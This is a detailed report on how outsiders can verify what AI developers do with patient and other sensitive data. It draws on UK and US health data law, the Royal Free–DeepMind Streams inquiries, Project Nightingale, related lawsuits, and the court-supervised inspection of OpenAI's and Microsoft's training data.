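# Verifying what AI developers do with sensitive data: lessons from health data governance

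## How patient data reaches AI developers, and what there is to verify

Health data governance is the set of laws, contracts and technical controls that determine who may use patients' records and for what. It became a concern for AI companies in the mid-2010s, when hospitals began sharing scans, test results and clinical notes with firms that build software to read images or predict illness. In an early case, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed in 2015 to let Google DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

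Patient data reaches AI developers by several routes. A hospital may buy a service from a company, which then handles live records on the hospital's behalf. The hospital may instead sign a development agreement and give the company a copy of old records, usually without names, to train a model on. Or the company's staff may log in to a platform that the health service controls and work on the data there. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, expects nearly all uses of data for planning and research to happen on such platforms in future.

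Following the data is mostly not a workable way to check on a company, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A hospital can record when scans leave its own systems, but any further copy on the company's servers leaves a trace only there, if at all, and the company controls those servers. Training makes the data even harder to trace. A model is a large file of numbers, which training software adjusts slightly, many thousands of times, until the model's answers on the training examples come close to the right ones. The finished file contains no list of those examples and no row for any patient. Statistical tests can sometimes hint at which examples were used, but this evidence is much weaker than a record.

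So an outsider has to look for evidence of what the company did. The legal terms for this are easier to follow with a case.

### One hospital and its paperwork

Suppose a hospital called Millbrook agrees to send 100,000 chest X-rays to an AI company. The company promises to use them only to train software that spots collapsed lungs. Twelve named engineers will have access, the X-rays will stay on the company's own servers, and the company will delete them after two years.

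Millbrook is the *data controller*, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The company is a *data processor* as long as it handles the X-rays only on Millbrook's instructions. *A guide to controllers and processors*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, says that whoever in fact determines the purposes and means is a controller, whatever the contract calls them. A processor that steps outside its instructions and sets its own purpose becomes a controller for that processing, with a controller's liability. If the company secretly trained a second product on the X-rays, its legal status would change without anyone at Millbrook knowing. Even without misconduct, the company is an awkward fit for the processor role, because the ICO lists a lack of interest in the end result as one sign of a processor, and the company hopes to sell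 the software.

A Millbrook radiologist who reads an X-ray to decide on treatment uses it for *direct care*. Training software on the same X-ray two years later is a *secondary use*. NHS England Digital's *Individual care and research and planning uses of data* classes screening programmes and a clinical team's checks on its own quality as care, but not drug research or demand forecasting. Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to keep their confidential information out of research and planning, but not out of direct care, so a body that classes a project as direct care also takes away patients' power to refuse. The ICO rejected that classification for the testing of an app at the Royal Free.

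*Pseudonymised data* are records in which a code has replaced names and numbers, but which may still be traceable to a person. Millbrook might label each X-ray with a study number and keep the key that links numbers to patients in its own locked system. The ICO's *Pseudonymisation* states that such data remain personal data for whoever holds the key. The ICO accepts that they may be anonymous for a recipient without the key, and data protection law does not govern anonymous information. So the better Millbrook disguises the X-rays, the less the law may control what the company does with them.

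A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is a document that sets out how an organisation will use data, who can see it, and what the risks and safeguards are. UK law requires one before an innovative technology processes health data on a large scale, so Millbrook would have to write one before sending out any X-rays.

An *access log* records who touched which data, when, and what they did with it. A line in Millbrook's log might show that a particular nurse opened a particular X-ray at 10.14 on a Tuesday. An *audit* is a check of such records against the rules. For example, Millbrook's privacy team might go through a month of log entries and check whether each person had a reason to look.

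NHS usage blurs the difference between a log and an audit. The government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, that "all access is audited". The answer then describes a report that managers *can* use to investigate complaints or look for misuse, so "audited" there seems to mean "logged". Logs can also be incomplete. An unnamed source told Computer Weekly that analysts who query the underlying databases directly can retrieve patients' details without leaving an auditable record. That is one anonymous account, but it is a reason to check whether any log covers every means of access.

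### Verification and assurance

*Verification* here means that an outsider checks a claim against evidence the claimant does not control. *Assurance* is a statement by the claimant, or by someone it chose, that the claim is true.

In 2026, the paperwork for the NHS Federated Data Platform turned out to be wrong about who could see patient data. The platform brings NHS records together to help run services, and the US company Palantir supplies its software. The National Data Guardian, the independent adviser on the use of health and care data in England, reviewed the platform's data protection impact assessment alongside the Information Commissioner's Office. The assessment said that only NHS staff with a legitimate need would see identifiable patient information. After press reports contradicted this, the programme team confirmed that some external contractors also had access. "We were not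 aware of this," the National Data Guardian wrote in June. In late July, NHS England admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose Palantir staff's access (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*).

Two expert bodies had reviewed the DPIA, but they could not have found the error by reading it, because the document was itself the claim that needed checking. A list of the accounts with permission to open the data would probably have exposed the error in minutes.

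Assurance is still useful because it costs little and identifies who made a promise. Someone who signs a false statement may also face penalties, but only if someone discovers the falsehood.

Who counts as an outsider depends on who is making the claim. Millbrook is an outsider to the company's promise about the twelve engineers, so an auditor it appoints can verify that promise. But when Millbrook tells its patients that their X-rays are safe, the hospital is making the claim, so a report from its own auditor is assurance rather than verification.

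### Five claims, and who holds the evidence

Outsiders want to check five things: who had access to the data, for what purpose, what was trained on it, what was taken out, and what was deleted. The details for Millbrook are as follows.

| Claim | What the company tells Millbrook | Evidence that would settle it | Who normally holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the twelve engineers opened the X-rays | Account permissions, and access logs for every route, including administrators and direct database queries | Millbrook before the transfer, the company after it |
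| Purpose | The engineers worked only on the collapsed-lung software | Project records, code, internal messages, staff testimony | The company |
| Training | No other model learned from the X-rays | A list of the files that went into each training run, for all the company's models | The company |
| Export | No X-ray left the company's servers | Network and file-transfer records, contracts with subcontractors | The company and its cloud supplier |
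| Deletion | No copy remains after two years | An inventory of all copies, deletion records, the state of the backups | The company and its cloud supplier |

Millbrook has good evidence of what happens to the X-rays until it transfers them, and almost none afterwards. If the X-rays stayed at Millbrook and the engineers worked on them there, Millbrook would have evidence of at least access and export.

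Some of the claims are harder to verify than others, even with full cooperation. A log can show that an engineer opened a file but not why, so evidence of purpose usually has to come from messages and testimony. The company could publish a fingerprint of every file it used to train the collapsed-lung model (a short code, computed from the file, that changes if the file changes). Millbrook could then confirm that its X-rays were on the list. It could not confirm that no other model was trained on them unless it had reason to believe that it had seen the lists for all the models and that they were complete.

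Deletion is also hard to verify, because no record can prove that a copy does not exist somewhere else. Under the ICO's *What needs to be included in the contract?*, a processor must delete or return the data when the contract ends, as the controller chooses, and must delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them. The ICO accepts that deleting backups may take longer, provided that the processor puts them beyond use in the meantime. These terms cover personal data and copies of it. A model trained on 100,000 X-rays is not clearly either, so a contract that doesn't mention the model could lead to a dispute later.

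### Who may demand what

**Hospitals** have the strongest routine powers to check in the UK. Article 28 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires a processor to give the controller all the information needed to show compliance, and to allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor it appoints. The ICO also expects controllers to carry out routine checks in proportion to the risk (*Processor compliance reviews*). However, Article 28 applies to processors. If the company is a controller in its own right, as a firm developing its own product may well be, Millbrook has only the audit rights it negotiated.

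US law requires less of the hospital. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a hospital must sign a contract with any "business associate" that handles identifiable records for it. HIPAA's term for what the contractor provides is "satisfactory assurances". The hospital need not check that the contractor keeps to the contract, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Is a covered entity liable for the actions of its business associates*. It must act only if it learns of a serious breach.

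**Independent auditors** have no powers of their own in either country, so they can see only what a hospital's contract or a regulator's order entitles them to see.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, can demand information from both controllers and processors, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 widened its powers. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), the ICO now has explicit power to require documents. It can also order a person to attend an interview, and make an organisation commission and pay for a technical report on, for instance, how its encryption works. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer in an interview is a crime. The technical report falls somewhere between assurance and verification, because the ICO writes the specification but the organisation under investigation normally chooses the author. In *One year on* (June 2026),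 the ICO confirmed that it can already use the new powers in the most serious cases, though it had yet to publish its final procedural guidance. The National Data Guardian can advise and challenge but has no powers to investigate or enforce.

In the US, the HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) shows that contractors must open their internal practices, books and records to HHS, and Congress has also told HHS to audit hospitals and insurers periodically. But these powers extend only as far as HIPAA does, and HHS places no restrictions on de-identified health information. One way to de-identify records is to remove 18 listed identifiers, such as names and email addresses, provided the hospital does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. If Millbrook were in the US, it could do this to its X-rays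 and send them to any company on any terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (updated March 2026) lists how the rule applies to research data used for training AI among the issues before Congress.

Patients in the UK can ask for a copy of their data, object to some uses, and claim compensation from controllers and processors. Since June 2026 controllers must also run a complaints process and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. None of these gives patients a right to read the access log. NHS England Digital's *Guidance for patients and service users* advises anyone worried about who has looked at their records to speak to the organisation, for example to its data protection officer. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)* that NHS England refuses to show patients the audit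 trail.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020), American patients can ask a hospital for a list of everyone to whom it disclosed their records in the past six years, with dates and purposes. The list leaves out de-identified data and disclosures for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which make up most disclosures. If a research project used the records of 50 or more people, the hospital may instead describe the project and tell the patient that their record "may or may not" have been part of it.

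**Courts** can order a company to hand over internal documents and can take testimony under oath, so they are among the few bodies that can obtain evidence about a company's purpose in using data. They act only when somebody brings a case, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so American patients must rely on other laws.

**Researchers** cannot demand anything, but they can test a model that a company has released. In the UK they can also test whether pseudonymised data can be traced back to individuals, although re-identifying someone without the controller's consent is otherwise a crime. To stay within the law, they must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, must not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must report a successful re-identification to the ICO or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible.

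## What official inquiries found about two hospital partnerships

In July 2015 clinicians at the Royal Free asked DeepMind for help with acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that affects 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital. Patients have few or no symptoms at first, and the main warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, built an app called Streams that checks blood test results and sends an alert to a doctor's or nurse's iPhone with the patient's history. Streams ran a standard formula that NHS England had issued to hospitals, and did not use AI (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). The panel was a group of outsiders whom DeepMind had appointed to scrutinise its health work.

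The trust signed an agreement with Google UK on 30 September 2015. In October and November it sent DeepMind the 1.6 million patients' records, which were identifiable and went back five years. A record was often just a single blood test, according to the Royal Free's *Key Q&A for media*, which the trust prepared for journalists a year later. The trust then tested a prototype of Streams, with DeepMind's technical support, on 13 days: three in December 2015, seven in February 2016 and three in May. Those dates come from the Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian.

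The national formula uses one year of creatinine results. The trust argued in the same letter that doctors also look at older tests and past transplants, and that a missing history could lead to avoidable harm "once Streams is fully deployed". This is a reasonable argument for the finished service, since anyone might turn up at the hospital, but it doesn't explain why the trust needed 1.6 million people's records for 13 days of testing.

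The public learned the scale of the transfer from a journalist. The trust had announced the app in February 2016 without saying how much data it involved or what kind. Two months later, Hal Hodson reported in New Scientist that the data would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions, as the legal article *Private by default* recounts. Within weeks, the ICO and the National Data Guardian were questioning the trust.

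### The National Data Guardian's letters

Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, first wrote to the trust on 12 May 2016. Her role had no statutory basis yet, so she depended on the trust's cooperation. The trust did cooperate, and its representatives and DeepMind's attended a meeting of her advisory panel two weeks after her letter. Correspondence continued until February 2017. The National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) lists eleven documents that the trust sent her in November 2016. They include the contracts, a patient leaflet, a banner design and a privacy impact assessment (the older name for a DPIA) dated about a year after the transfer. The list contains no access logs and nothing from DeepMind's servers.

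The trust told Caldicott that it had worked with DeepMind on its answers, so she was relying on assurance from the two organisations she was asking about. This mattered less because the trust's own answers undermined its legal argument. The trust said that it had relied on *implied consent for direct care*, the principle that lets hospital staff share a patient's records with others treating that patient without asking each time. In June, Caldicott (2016), in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel*, wrote that she understood a few clinicians were using the app, Streams, as a pilot. The trust corrected her in July, saying that it had only run small tests of a prototype and that nobody would rely on Streams for patient care until the safety checks were complete. But if nobody was using the app to treat patients, sharing the records could hardly count as direct care.

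Caldicott drew that conclusion in October, in the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the Information Commissioner. She also objected that the trust described DeepMind as a data processor, though parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers, and that the trust had passed on blood test results from GPs, which the contract didn't cover. She wanted to suggest that the trust consider taking the data back from DeepMind and suspending its monthly updates. By December she had agreed to let the ICO lead, and her letter to the trust that month left the suggestion out.

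She gave her settled view in a letter of 20 February 2017. She wrote that the trust had transferred the records to test Streams, not to provide direct care, according to IT Pro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*. The public learned of her view only in May, when Sky News obtained the letter. Her office had already refused a request for the earlier correspondence because the ICO was still investigating.

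Royal Free London replied that hospitals routinely use real patient data to check new systems, and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott did not object to testing itself and accepted that the NHS needed better guidance. The trust also said that it had controlled the data throughout, that there had been no AI research, and that the data had never reached any Google service.

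Caldicott could not check those last statements. Her June letter shows that she had tried to find out whether DeepMind was using the older records to improve the app. Someone at the May meeting seemed to have said that it was not, but there had been no time to explore the point. The trust replied in July, in one sentence, that nobody was using the historic data for app improvement, machine learning or developing algorithms. In the published correspondence, neither official came closer than this to checking what DeepMind had trained.

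### The Information Commissioner's ruling

On 3 July 2017, the ICO announced that its own investigation had found that the trust failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, which then governed the use of personal data. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that patients would not reasonably have expected their information to be used this way and that the trust should have been far more open about it.

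The trust had broken at least four of the Act's eight principles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017). Inside Privacy gives more of the ICO's reasoning. The trust had not shown that providing 1.6 million records was necessary or proportionate. Patients had a legal right to object to the processing, but knew too little about it to use that right. The ICO also found the original agreement with DeepMind inadequate.

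The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead it asked the trust to sign an *undertaking*, a formal promise that is not itself a statutory power. The trust had to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them.

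The law firm A&O Shearman (then Allen & Overy) thought a fine would have been hard to justify anyway, because the ICO would have had to show that the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Its commentary, *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, also notes that Streams could keep using the data while the trust fixed the problems.

The hospital was responsible for all four commitments. Denham had concluded that DeepMind was a processor acting for the trust, and the ICO's power to fine applied to controllers. Allen & Overy called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", since most of the criticisms would have applied if the hospital had built and tested the app alone. That is true of the criticisms the ICO made, but it may not be true of those it might have made if it had gone through DeepMind's records.

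DeepMind replied the same day. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, stressed that the trust had stayed in control and that nobody had raised any issue about the safety or security of the data. They also admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules, had not publicised the work when it began, and had signed a first contract that should have been much more detailed. The ICO's announcement indeed contains no criticism of DeepMind's security, but the ICO did not announce that it had tested that security either, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence that the data were safe.

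### DeepMind's own reviewers

The Independent Review Panel published its first report two days after the ICO's ruling. DeepMind had set up the panel in 2016, and its nine unpaid members did not sign non-disclosure agreements. They could spend £50,000 a year on experts without DeepMind's approval. These terms are generous for company-appointed reviewers, and the panel used them to commission work on DeepMind itself.

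The panel asked Peter Wainman, a technology lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind had been a data controller or a data processor and whether it had broken the law or breached patients' confidence. DeepMind let Wainman see unredacted documents and ask questions. He concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patients' confidence. The panel therefore treated any legal problem with the testing as a matter for the Royal Free. It had no role in reviewing the Royal Free and did not discuss these issues with the trust.

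The panel also hired an outside security company, First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the project and entered DeepMind's data centre. They reviewed the Streams app, the interface it uses to exchange data with other systems, and DeepMind's server setup, data centre and software development. They found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. One of the low-severity vulnerabilities was that the app did not require regular logins and kept a token containing the user's name on the device. First Base rated the data centre's security as excellent.

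This was good evidence that an intruder would have struggled to reach the records. First Base was looking for weaknesses, though, not checking what DeepMind's own engineers had done with the data. The access logs would have helped show that. In its answers for the media, the trust said that DeepMind logged every access to patient data, that DeepMind's information governance team reviewed the logs regularly, and that the Royal Free and the panel could review them too. In the parts of its 2017 and 2018 reports on security and data governance, the panel does not mention reviewing the logs. It praised DeepMind's plan for a tamper-evident log, the Verifiable Data Audit, which was still under development.

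There may have been one more outside check. The trust told Caldicott that the Health and Social Care Information Centre, then the NHS's data agency, had recently audited DeepMind's score on the Information Governance Toolkit, a set of NHS standards for handling data. The score was 100% at level 3. The trust did not explain in its letter what the auditors looked at.

The panel's briefing for journalists showed that its knowledge of DeepMind's work was incomplete. One member, the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, told reporters that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative then contacted Quartz to say that she might have misspoken and that Streams used no AI. The panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, said his interpretation was that DeepMind had originally planned to apply AI to the NHS's data but stepped back when it found the data in poor shape. Asked about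 this, the panel said it hadn't discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time (Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*). The panel had the best access to DeepMind but had not asked what the company wanted the records for, which was perhaps the most obvious question.

A year later the panel followed up on the vulnerabilities. DeepMind's reply described some fixes as complete and others as "planned", including one that had to wait for changes to other companies' software. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) nevertheless wrote that DeepMind had "now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for another security audit that year. Under changes to the panel's terms, DeepMind would have the final decision on new members. The panel also agreed to DeepMind's request for at least five working days' notice of anything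 the panel meant to publish outside its annual report.

### The 2018 audit

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit the ICO had asked for, and published it in June 2018. Because the trust chose its own auditor, the audit was closer to assurance than to verification, although the ICO would see the results.

Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Royal Free London said the audit found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, under the trust's direction, and that nothing in the audit cast doubt on the security of the data. The finding about purpose went further than anything the ICO had announced. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* lists the recommendations Linklaters made about the company. One was that DeepMind should continue to review and audit the activity of staff with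 approved remote access. Some DeepMind staff could therefore access the systems remotely, and DeepMind was at least partly responsible for monitoring them.

Linklaters did not look at the events that had caused the trouble. The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to the regulators in 2016, said Linklaters excluded any review of issues from before its appointment and did not answer whether the trust had been justified in collecting 1.6 million records. The group is a hostile reader, and some of its claims about Google's motives go well beyond the evidence, but it gives page references for these two points. It also objected that DeepMind still held eight years of data on every patient, including more than a million past patients.

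Caldicott also objected to the audit. When Denham asked for her opinion in August 2018, she replied that she fundamentally disagreed with one of the audit's central claims (National Data Guardian, 2018). Linklaters had argued that sharing information does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional, but Caldicott thought the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect. She noted that Linklaters relied heavily on a case from 2000 about anonymised information, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. She still did not accept that testing was direct care, and still had doubts about using so many records for a system that would help relatively few of the people in them.

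In 2017 the ICO criticised the trust for failing to justify the number of records. The audit the ICO then required did not cover that question, and the records stayed with DeepMind. The ICO told the trust to deal with the compliance issues in the audit "swiftly and robustly", IAPP's *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app* reported. It closed the case in July 2019, saying it had no outstanding concerns about the *current* processing of data in Streams.

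### Google takes over Streams

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and the team behind it would move to Google. The trust said that the terms on data would not change and that "nothing will change without our consent", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018). In September 2019 it replaced its DeepMind contracts with new ones with Google Health UK. The trust therefore kept a say, but in 2017 it had reassured patients that their data had never been shared with any Google service, and two years later its supplier was Google. The move also ended the Independent Review Panel.

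Google confirmed in August 2021 that it was shutting Streams down. In 2016 the trust had told journalists that DeepMind would return or destroy the data when their agreement ended. By the time Google closed the app, the ICO had finished with the case and the panel no longer existed, so only the trust was left to check that no copies remained. There seems to be no public evidence that it did.

### How much did anyone test DeepMind's conduct?

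As is commonly thought, the ICO and the National Data Guardian appear to have judged the legal basis and the hospital, and scarcely tested what DeepMind did. However, DeepMind received some outside scrutiny, as the five claims show.

| Claim | What the trust or DeepMind said | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Access | DeepMind logged every access and reviewed the logs | The trust and the panel could review the logs, but the published findings include no such review |
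| Purpose | DeepMind used the data only for Streams | Mills & Reeve found no breach of contract, and Linklaters agreed on the purpose for the period it covered |
| Training | Nobody used the data for AI research | Linklaters confirmed that Streams itself contained no AI; the published findings include no check of other models |
| Export | The data never reached Google services | First Base tested DeepMind's defences against intruders |
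| Deletion | DeepMind would return or destroy the data at the end | No published check |

The best checks came from people whom DeepMind or the trust had paid, directly or through the panel. First Base probably came closest to verification, because its analysts inspected the systems themselves and DeepMind did not choose the firm directly. The panel chose it, although DeepMind had chosen the panel.

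The defence that the regulators had no reason to go further is partly circular. It holds that nobody had produced evidence that DeepMind had misused the records, and that the law made the hospital answerable for them. Kwon, in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*, summed up the two reports of July 2017 as finding that only the NHS had broken the law. But DeepMind escaped blame because it was a processor, and whether a company is a processor depends on whether it kept to the hospital's purposes. The contract is one piece of evidence about that, though Caldicott had thought it ambiguous. The company's internal messages and training records would be better evidence, but nobody reported examining them.

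As a result, suspicions about DeepMind can be neither confirmed nor ruled out. medConfidential has since alleged, without offering evidence, that DeepMind built an AI from the Royal Free's data and locked it away, though the group concedes that there was "insufficient evidence available externally either way". The trust says no AI research took place. DeepMind probably did what it said, given that two sets of lawyers found nothing wrong, but a regulator with the power to inspect could have given a firmer answer. Patients later sued Google over Streams, and the High Court struck out the claim in 2023.

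### Project Nightingale

A much larger transfer in the US led to an official inquiry that produced even less. On 11 November 2019 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Google had been working with Ascension, a Catholic health system with 2,600 hospitals, surgeries and other sites in 21 states, under the code name Project Nightingale. Google was receiving test results, diagnoses and hospital records with patients' names and dates of birth. According to the newspaper, neither patients nor their doctors knew, and at least 150 Google employees could see much of the data. The Guardian, which had heard from an anonymous whistleblower on the project, put the number of patients at up to 50 million.

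Google and Ascension confirmed the partnership the same day. Google said it was moving Ascension's records to its cloud and building tools for Ascension's staff, that a HIPAA business associate agreement governed the work, and that it would not combine patient data with its consumer data. It also pointed out that it had named Ascension as a customer on an earnings call that July. If the arrangement was as Google described it, Ascension did not need patients' permission, and Google probably would not have appeared on the list of disclosures that a patient can request.

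The Royal Free's central problem would therefore have been much smaller in the US. HIPAA lets a hospital give identifiable records to a contractor for the hospital's own operations, so the hospital need not stretch the meaning of direct care. The remaining questions were mostly factual ones about which Google employees had opened the records and whether Google was using them only for Ascension or also to develop products to sell to others.

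The HHS Office for Civil Rights opened an inquiry within days. Its director, Roger Severino, said it would look into the mass collection of records to make sure HIPAA's protections were in place. Three US senators also questioned Google that month, and in March 2020 they wrote to Ascension because they considered Google's answers incomplete. The Office for Civil Rights does not appear to have published any result from its inquiry.

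## What lawsuits over patient and user data brought to light

Patients could also find out what the companies had done with their records by suing and using the court's power to obtain documents and testimony, which English courts call disclosure and American courts call discovery. This gives private citizens something close to a regulator's power to inspect, if their case lasts long enough. Two lawsuits over patient records ended too early for this. A group of news publishers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got far enough for their experts to search the company's training data.

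### Prismall v Google and DeepMind

Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose records the Royal Free had sent to DeepMind for Streams. He first claimed under data protection law. Then, in 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case, *Lloyd v Google*, that people could not claim compensation under the Data Protection Act 1998 merely for losing control of their data, and that each of them had to show damage or distress. Prismall dropped his claim and brought a new one, arguing that sending the records to DeepMind and using them in Streams without specific consent was a misuse of private information (Clifford Chance, *Is this the end of the road for data privacy class actions*, 2023).

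Prismall brought a *representative action*, in which one person sues for a group whose members need not sign up. Every member must have the same interest in the claim, so he could not rely on facts about particular patients, such as a diagnosis of HIV. The judge had to ask whether the claim would fail for what UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) calls the "lowest common denominator" claimant. Among the Streams patients, this might be someone whose only record was a routine blood test.

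Mrs Justice Heather Williams struck out the claim in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* in May 2023 and entered summary judgment for the companies (Kamil, 2023). The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024. It found that some of the 1.6 million people represented had no realistic prospect of showing that they could reasonably expect privacy in the records, or that the intrusion was more than trivial (Morrison Foerster, *All Class, No Action*). The appeal judges added that representative claims of this kind would always be very difficult to bring, because so much depends on each person's circumstances. Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers thought the ruling had probably ended representative claims over personal information (*End of the road for representative information law claims*, 2025).

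The case never reached trial, and the judges' reasoning was about the patients rather than DeepMind, so no court tested evidence of what DeepMind's engineers had done with the records. The ICO had criticised the trust for sending so many records without good reason. Sending so many probably helped Google in court, because it meant the group included many patients with little to complain about.

### Dinerstein v Google

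In 2017 the University of Chicago and its hospital began working with Google on models to predict which patients would return to hospital and what might happen to them next. The university gave Google the records of every adult treated at the hospital between January 2010 and June 2016. It had "de-identified" the records, a term that Pallmeyer, the trial judge in *Dinerstein v. Google*, put in quotation marks.

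Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued Google and the university in 2019. He argued that the records were not really anonymous in Google's hands, because Google could combine them with its other data and work out who the patients were (Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023)). This is technically plausible. If a record includes treatment dates, for example, Google might be able to match them with the location history of a patient's phone.

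The trial judge dismissed the case in 2020 because the complaint did not state a valid legal claim. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit appeal court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that Dinerstein lacked *standing*, the right to bring a case in a federal court, which requires an actual or imminent injury to the person suing. Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* summarises the finding as a failure to plausibly allege a concrete injury that the defendants had caused. The university had removed identifying details, and the mere possibility that Google could restore them was not enough for standing.

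The best proof that Google had identified Dinerstein would have been in Google's own logs and code. He could get those only through a lawsuit, which he could not pursue without first showing that he had been harmed. The court's decision is defensible, since otherwise anyone could demand a company's records on the basis of a suspicion. But because the court dismissed the case for lack of standing, no judge examined evidence on whether Google had handled the records properly or ruled on the question.

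### How the news publishers inspected the training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Other publishers brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. Within two months, the Times asked OpenAI for a complete list of the items in its training data. OpenAI instead offered to let the publishers inspect whatever training data for ChatGPT's models it found after "a reasonable search".

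At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had no tools for searching the data efficiently. They proposed that the publishers search it themselves in a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops supplied by OpenAI. Much of this history comes from News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. The account is partisan, though the publishers support it with transcripts and letters.

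OpenAI agreed to much the same terms that month with a group of authors suing it in California. It had never before let outsiders see its training data, according to Futurism. The authors' representatives had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, and could take notes but not copy any data (Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024)).

The fullest published rules in the Times case cover Microsoft's data, not OpenAI's. They concern data for *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer adjusts how a trained model behaves. The two sides agreed the rules in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, approved them. An inspection goes like this:

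1. The publishers tell Microsoft who is coming at least five business days before a person's first visit. Each visitor must sign a non-disclosure agreement.
2. Microsoft chooses a secure location and puts the data on a laptop with no access to unauthorised computers or devices. The room is open during office hours, but automated searches can run around the clock if the publishers give notice.
3. Visitors show photo ID, sign in and out, and leave phones, cameras, computers and drives outside.
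4. They search the data with the tools on the laptop. If they want other software, they must have a licence for it and normally supply it a week ahead. Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse to install it.
5. They take notes on a separate computer. They may write down file names, the number of hits and how closely a text matched, but may not copy the data or encrypt the notes. At the end of the day they can take the notes away on a drive, with Microsoft supervising the copying.
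6. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying data.
7. If the publishers want an extract for a court filing, they save it in a folder called "Print Request" with its exact location in the data. Microsoft has seven business days to hand it over or object. If they can't settle the objection between them, the publishers can take it to the judge.

Only lawyers, experts and others whom the court's confidentiality order allows can see any of this, so the publishers' own journalists presumably cannot.

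Searching the files gives much more direct evidence than an outsider can get by testing the finished model. An expert who finds an article in them has proved that the company had a copy, but finding nothing proves much less, because the company being checked chose the room, ran the computers and decided which files counted as training data. Anthropic, another AI developer, agreed to similar terms in a suit by authors, and also had to supply a directory of the data with brief descriptions, which is helpful but also written by the company (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025)).

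### The lost search results

The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week using OpenAI's sandbox, and said that OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused to install some software. Austin (2024) reported that the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the two virtual machines that the company had set aside for the publishers.

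The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its work, and that the Times needed only to run its searches again. Even if this is all true, the inspectors were keeping their evidence on a machine owned by the company they were inspecting. They then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

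OpenAI may have been able to run such searches all along. In June 2024 it sent the publishers a list of search terms that included the word "Giraffe". Project Giraffe was OpenAI's internal work on *regurgitation*, the tendency of a model to repeat its training text word for word. The publishers wrote to OpenAI about the project's datasets in February 2025 and spent more than a year trying to get a clear answer. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified about the project in April 2026. Wang had found him badly prepared the first time and ordered OpenAI to produce him again. According to the publishers, he admitted that OpenAI had built tools to search its training data for their articles and had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, by June 2023.

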